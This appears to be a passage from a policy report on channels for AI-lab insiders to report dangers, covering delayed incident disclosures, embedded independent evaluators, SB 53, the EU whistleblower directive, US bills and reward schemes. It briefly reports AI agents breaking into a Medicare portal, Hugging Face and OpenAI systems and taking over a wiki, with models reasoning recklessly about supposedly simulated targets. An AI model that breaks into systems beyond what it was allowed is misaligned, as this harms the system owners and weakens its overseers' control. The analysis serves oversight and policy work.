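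The German wiki is missing from this table because OpenAI has not said when it learned of the activity. Visits to the site from OpenAI's network began on 21 June, and the agents' edits stopped the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). If those visitors were staff who understood what they were seeing, OpenAI kept the incident quiet for about 11 weeks. But the visits alone don't show who knew or whether they told anyone senior.

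Australia's government also learned late of the Medicare break-in. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August but did not tell the agency until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, and news of the incident took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Even a true report from the company responsible can be delayed, so an outside recipient needs someone who can quickly recognise an urgent report.

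OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so it could give agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). By contrast, within three days of finding the first three incidents, Anthropic had told the organisations it could reach.

Because Anthropic disclosed the incidents quickly, it later had to correct its first explanation. Its July announcement described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had apparently believed the targets were simulated. In September, the company concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased and reckless way, and that it should not have relied so much on what Claude said it believed. Disclosing quickly was still better for the victims, who could start securing their systems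 before anyone fully understood the model's behaviour.

### Evaluators with staff-like access

Anthropic's correction also shows why outsiders might want to check a company's own account. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a White House accord in which AI developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Evaluators with access similar to an employee's are a third kind of channel. They work inside the company and can question staff, but they belong to another organisation and can publish what they find.

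On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such access for a team from METR, the nonprofit that had reviewed its sabotage report. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains, but it can require the removal of certain sensitive findings.

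On 5 November METR published an assessment of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, based on more than eleven weeks of work and about fifteen staff interviews. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic may have had good commercial or security reasons, but the redactions kept readers from checking much of the reasoning themselves. Readers at least knew that evidence was missing, which they often wouldn't know if the company had written the report itself.

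In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. An evaluator can refuse to delay, but may find that hard if it hopes to be invited back.

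The agreed scope of an investigation can limit it as much as redactions do. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Nolan reports that they had six days of access. That period excluded the warnings in May and June and the agents' further break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI described these events in its own report but did not ask the outside researchers to check its account of them.

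Preparing for an outside review can expose problems before the evaluators start work. Anthropic discovered its fourth break-in, which its first search had missed, while collecting records for METR.

Outside evaluators are less useful to worried employees who cannot approach them. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the break-ins allows staff to share confidential information with the investigators. It is less clear whether an employee could contact METR unprompted about an unrelated danger, or whether OpenAI's staff could do so with its four evaluators. OpenAI's staff have reason to want a written answer, since the company dismissed a researcher who had been METR's technical contact.

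Interviews alone would rarely uncover a problem known only to a small team. If five people at a company of 2,000 knew of a skipped test, and an evaluator interviewed 15 employees at random, the chance of interviewing any of the five would be about 4%. Evaluators can improve those odds by choosing people whose work is relevant, as nuclear inspectors did at the Saint Lucie plant. But unlike a plant owner, who cannot send the NRC's inspectors away, a company can end an evaluator's access when the agreement expires.

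## Laws and proposals for AI insiders

A company can't withdraw rights that a statute gives its staff, though it can end an evaluator's access. The table compares two laws in force with three proposals in the US Congress. Only one of the five would pay people who report, and it covers chip smuggling rather than dangerous models.

| | Who it protects | What they must reasonably believe | Who can receive the report | Payment |
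|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Employees who handle the most serious risks; other employees only for breaches of law | A catastrophic risk endangers the public, or the developer has broken SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people at the company | None |
| EU whistleblower directive (in force) | Employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders, helpers and relatives | Someone has broken EU law, including the AI Act | The employer, an authority or, in some cases, the public | None |
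| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | The company has broken federal law or failed to respond properly to a serious danger | The employer, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress | None |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Current and former employees and contractors | The company has broken federal law or, probably, created a serious danger | The employer, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress | None |
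| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act (bill) | People who report illegal chip exports | Someone has broken the export rules | The Commerce Department | 10 to 30% of the fine |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" when they report a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which covers only suspected violations of law, now including violations of SB 53. LawAI notes that the first group could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide.

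Contractors, who often test models for AI companies, belong to neither group. Legislators removed them from the bill late in the process, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Other amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the narrower eligibility. "Illusion" is too strong, because SB 53 made some kinds of concealment illegal, and any employee can report those. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must summarise the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new model, and must not make materially false statements about those risks. In section one's example of a withheld test result,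 releasing the model might be legal, but leaving the result out of the summary probably wouldn't be.

The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out some serious dangers. It doesn't cover a cyberattack, however large, that a person directs a model to carry out. It also excludes LawAI's example of a model that gives terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives, because the only weapons it lists are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

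The largest developers must give anyone who uses the anonymous internal channel a monthly update on the investigation. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use this channel, but needs "reasonable cause" to be protected from retaliation. For example, an engineer might honestly believe and report a rumour that colleagues skipped a test. If the company identifies and dismisses the engineer, a court could decide that the rumour was not reasonable cause.

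Employees who do qualify have quite good remedies. The burden of proof is the same as in the *Murray* case, and a court can issue a temporary order against the retaliation as soon as there is reasonable cause to believe it happened. Such an order could help an employee long before a final judgment, which Murray still lacked 13 years after his dismissal. The state's own fine for retaliation is much weaker, at up to $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of the $500 million annual revenue threshold for a large frontier developer.

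ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so it must depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and its own suspicions. The number of tips is still unknown. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the employee reports the office has reviewed. These annual reports will leave out concerns that staff raised only inside their companies, so they can't show what share of problems either channel surfaced.

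New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues note in *Trust but Verify* (2026).

### The EU's reporting tool and directive

The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting tool for whistleblowers in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions through the tool. The Commission does not seem to have published how many reports it has received.

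Protection from dismissal comes not from the tool but from the EU whistleblower directive of 2019, which has covered breaches of the EU AI Act since 2 August 2026. The directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true, and lets them go to an authority without telling their employer first. They can also go public if the authority fails to act in time or the danger is imminent. None of the US laws and bills in the table gives AI staff that right to go public.

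The directive covers only breaches of law, but the AI Act prohibits more dangerous practices than US law does. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks and to protect the models from theft. The withheld result, the skipped cyberattack test and the poorly protected weights from section one could all breach the Act.

The directive's main limitation is geographical. Most frontier developers are American, and an engineer in San Francisco could report to the AI Office but probably couldn't use the directive to challenge a dismissal.

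### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 as S.1792, and the House version is H.R.3460. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment was still a proposal when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about it in August 2026.

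Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, explain why the bill covers dangers as well as lawbreaking. In their example, which resembles the withheld test result in section one, a company releases a model that its own tests show can carry out devastating cyberattacks, and it is unclear whether this is illegal. Under the bill, an employee could report the release to the government as a "substantial and specific danger", a standard that has protected federal employees for decades. The bill also covers security weaknesses that could let foreign countries or others steal model weights, so an engineer could report a weakness before a theft happens.

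However, the bill protects reports of a danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, recommend deleting this condition, which no other federal whistleblower law contains. They are right, because a company that adds a weak filter after a frightening test result can argue that it responded. The employee must then prove both that the danger was real and that the response was inadequate.

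The bill's remedies would also undercompensate many AI staff. Someone who wins a case would get their job back, twice their lost pay and other damages. An engineer on $300,000 who is out of work for a year would get $600,000 for lost pay, but might also have lost $2 million of unvested equity. Gitau and colleagues say that courts have not settled whether such equity counts, and want the bill to include it explicitly. They also want the bill to cover retaliation that affects a person's visa, since a foreign engineer who loses a job may have to leave the country.

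The bill covers a company's employees and contractors, so it would not protect outside evaluators, such as METR researchers, from the companies they test. Gitau and colleagues suggest covering anyone who has access to a company's systems under a written agreement. These people would need a different remedy, such as a court order restoring their access, because double back pay would not help a researcher whose own employer is still paying them.

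The bill includes no fine for retaliation. Gitau and colleagues propose a fine of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. A fine that large would deter retaliation much better than California's $10,000 fine.

### The Great American AI Act draft

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Its whistleblower section resembles Grassley's bill, with double back pay and a ban on contracts that waive employees' rights. It defines an "AI violation" as a breach of federal law, which seems to exclude dangers that break no law. But it also protects the kinds of disclosures listed in the statute for federal employees, including those about substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Courts would have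 to work out how rules written for government staff apply to a private company, so Congress should name such dangers directly.

The draft would also block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, possibly including parts of SB 53. California's general whistleblower statute would survive because it applies to every industry, but employees couldn't use it to report violations of the blocked laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

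In July 2026, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from the draft. It proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

### A reward for tips about smuggled chips

Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in 2025. The bill would reward people who reveal illegal exports of advanced AI chips, for example to China. It uses the same 10 to 30% formula as the SEC program.

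The formula suits smuggling fairly well because the exporter has broken a clear rule, and investigators can check shipping records and count the chips. Fines can also be large, because US export law allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of an illegal sale. If a company smuggled $50 million worth of chips and paid the maximum of $100 million, the tipster would receive between $10 million and $30 million. An engineer who reported that a model was dangerous would receive nothing.

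### What a share of the fine would be worth

No AI safety law pays whistleblowers a share of its fines, but we can use the maximum fines to calculate what a share could be worth. California's law caps fines at $1 million per violation. The US draft has the same cap but counts each day of certain audit-rule breaches as a separate violation. The EU AI Act lets regulators fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

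| | Maximum fine | 10% share | 30% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| SB 53 before the late amendments, one violation | $10 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| US draft, audit breach lasting 90 days | $90 million | $9 million | $27 million |
| EU AI Act, developer with revenue of $20 billion | $600 million | $60 million | $180 million |

Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity at risk. The largest award for a single SB 53 violation, a 30% share of the maximum penalty, would be $300,000, or about 15% of that amount. The award would exceed his equity only if the company paid the maximum penalty for at least seven violations. An employee also couldn't be sure of receiving an award, and if the chance of receiving $300,000 were 10%, the expected award would be $30,000.

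A program that copied the SEC's rules exactly would pay nothing for a single violation of SB 53, because the SEC pays only when sanctions exceed $1 million and SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million. Before the amendments, a 30% share of the penalty could have been worth $3 million, enough to replace Kokotajlo's equity.

Awards based on the EU's fines could be too large. A $180 million award would be far more than anyone needs to make up for a lost career, and the prospect of one could make colleagues suspicious of each other. Lawmakers could solve this by capping awards.

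Neither a cap nor a bigger fine would help when dangerous conduct is legal, because the fine, and any share of it, would be zero. Lawmakers could outlaw more kinds of dangerous conduct, as the EU has done, but they can't anticipate every danger from a technology that changes quickly. They could also set the payment independently of the fine.

### Fixed payments from a public fund

A public fund could pay a fixed sum for an important report even if the company has broken no law, but it would have to pay far more than the $30,000 maximum under the Justice Department's new program.

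Suppose an engineer has a 30% chance of losing $2 million by reporting, an expected loss of $600,000. If the fund pays for half of such reports, the award has to exceed $1.2 million to make reporting worthwhile for an engineer with no moral motive. A fund of $25 million, the amount the Treasury committed to the Justice Department's program, could pay about 20 such awards. That would be cheap if even one of the reports prevented a catastrophe, but a legislature might find it hard to defend paying $1.2 million to someone who already earns several hundred thousand dollars a year.

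Deciding which reports deserve payment would be harder than raising the money. Experts disagree about how dangerous models are, and if a company removes a danger in time, no harm occurs to confirm the warning. The fund could avoid much of this difficulty by paying for reports of facts instead of predictions. Investigators can establish from records whether a company skipped a test it had told the public it would run, or kept a result from its board, without agreeing on how much harm the model might have caused. This rule would exclude correct warnings about dangers that the company had openly discussed and accepted, so it would work best for reports of concealment.

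### Private funds for legal costs and lost pay

A charity could instead promise to cover what people lose by reporting. This reduces L, the loss from retaliation, in the inequality from section one, whereas an award increases A.

If an engineer who reports a concern has a 30% chance of losing $500,000 in pay and legal fees, full compensation would cost the charity $150,000 on average. An award with a 10% chance of being paid would have to be $1.5 million to offset the same expected loss, and would cost the charity the same on average. But the award would leave nine out of ten reporters with nothing, including some who lose their jobs, while compensation would go to everyone who suffers the loss. Most people would prefer compensation. It also gives people less reason to invent a story, because a liar would get back only what they lost, although someone who expects to be fired for poor work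 might still be tempted.

A charity with $5 million could compensate ten people who each lost $500,000, but only two who each lost $2 million of equity. It would also have to decide whether a dismissal was retaliation, often without seeing the company's evidence. Legal fees are a better use of the money, since the charity can pay them before anyone knows who is right. A lawyer can also keep the employee from sending the wrong document to the wrong person and losing legal protection.

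### An independent advice line

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, has proposed an AI safety hotline that would let lab staff discuss a worry informally and confidentially with independent experts before deciding whether to report it. It is meant for people who have noticed something odd but aren't sure it matters. The employer would not run it, so it would not be an internal hotline as defined here.

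Good advice could reduce false reports considerably. In section five's invented example, an engineer who reported every warning sign was right about 19% of the time. Suppose 100 such engineers call the line, and the experts talk 80% of the mistaken callers out of reporting, but also 10% of those who are right. About 17 true reports and 16 false ones would remain, so just over half would be true, but about two real dangers would go unreported. For very serious dangers, the experts should therefore discourage a report only when they are quite sure the caller is mistaken.

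The law is a bigger obstacle to a line staffed by independent experts. SB 53 and the federal proposals protect reports to officials and to people inside the company, but not conversations with independent experts, so an engineer who described a confidential test result to the line could be fired. Callers could ask hypothetical questions, such as whether a certain kind of result would be alarming, but the experts' answers would be less reliable without the details. Lawyers could instead run the line and consult experts without naming the company. Few people are likely to call without some such arrangement, because OpenAI has dismissed staff who had talked to outside groups.

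### A government office with technical staff

All of these proposals work better if a competent official receives the report. LawAI recommends that any federal law create a formal hotline or office for reporting AI risks. Employees would then know where to report, and the office can learn to store sensitive information securely.

California doesn't yet have such an office. The attorney general's whistleblower hotline refers calls to other agencies, and LawAI warns that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives companies' incident reports but lacks clear power to make them change anything. A tip about a danger that breaks no law could therefore reach the right agency without leading to any change.

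The Great American AI Act draft contains the beginnings of a better system for whistleblowers, although it doesn't present it as one. It would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law. The center would test models, and its director could order an extra audit of a large developer at any time to check compliance. If an engineer told the center that colleagues had skipped a test, auditors could look for the results, so the engineer wouldn't have to smuggle out documents. But the draft should also clearly protect engineers who speak directly to the private auditors, which it doesn't do now.

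The office would probably be small. The US nuclear regulator handles 261 allegations a year, and there are far fewer frontier developers than nuclear plants. Hiring would be difficult, because the people best able to judge AI models can earn much more building them. An office in the executive branch might also ignore reports that embarrassed the current administration, as the Justice Department could with qui tam suits. The draft would help by also letting staff report to members of Congress.

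### Leaks of secrets and dangerous information

The most serious objection to these laws and proposals is that a report may contain information that should stay secret. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let companies steal each other's methods by hiring an employee who knows them. Publishing details of a model's dangerous ability could also help others reproduce it.

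The US proposals deal with this by limiting who can receive a report. Bullock and Arnold note that Grassley's bill does not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. SB 53 also exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law. These limits are reasonable if officials act on what they receive. Gitau and colleagues would also protect people who go public after other routes have failed or when the danger is imminent, as the EU does. Employees can usually leave out the instructions when they warn the public that a model helps people make weapons, and a law could protect only warnings that do so.

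US law also has a gap that could expose careful employees to lawsuits. Since 2016, a federal statute has given people immunity for revealing trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity might not cover an engineer who gave an agency secret test results about a danger that breaks no law. Grassley's bill might stop the company from dismissing the engineer, but the threat of a trade secrets lawsuit could still deter the report. Congress should extend the immunity to every report that the bill protects.

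An employee can also reveal less by reporting only a document's name and date, which may be enough for an agency with the power to demand the document from the company.

### Trust, floods of tips and delay

Rewards could also damage trust inside the labs. Researchers discuss half-formed worries with colleagues every day, and they might stop if a colleague could earn $1 million by reporting them. Managers might restrict information to fewer people, as in the model of very large rewards in section one. There is no direct evidence on how AI staff would react. Paying only for reports of deliberate concealment would reduce the problem, because nobody could earn money from a teammate's honest mistake. Immunity like that given to pilots could encourage people to admit their own mistakes.

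A reward open to everyone would almost certainly attract a flood of AI-written tips, as curl's bounty did. An AI program could instead pay only employees and contractors, as the US car safety regulator does. That would limit claimants to the several thousand people who work for AI developers. A lawyer could confirm to the office that a client works for a developer without naming the client. Some insiders would also send AI-written reports, but they could not simply open a new account and try again after sending a bad one.

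Finally, a reward based on a fine can tempt people to wait. Under the US draft, each extra day of an audit breach can add $1 million to the fine. If a tipster received 10 to 30%, waiting a month could add $3 million to $9 million to the award. The SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay, but it has to prove what the person knew and when. A fixed payment removes most of the temptation, and a payment that shrinks over time gives people a reason to report early. If an award of $1.2 million fell by $10,000 for each day after the employee learned of the problem, a month's delay would cost them $300,000. The award should shrink more slowly for someone who reported internally at once and was waiting for an answer, since otherwise it would punish people for giving their employer a chance to fix the problem.
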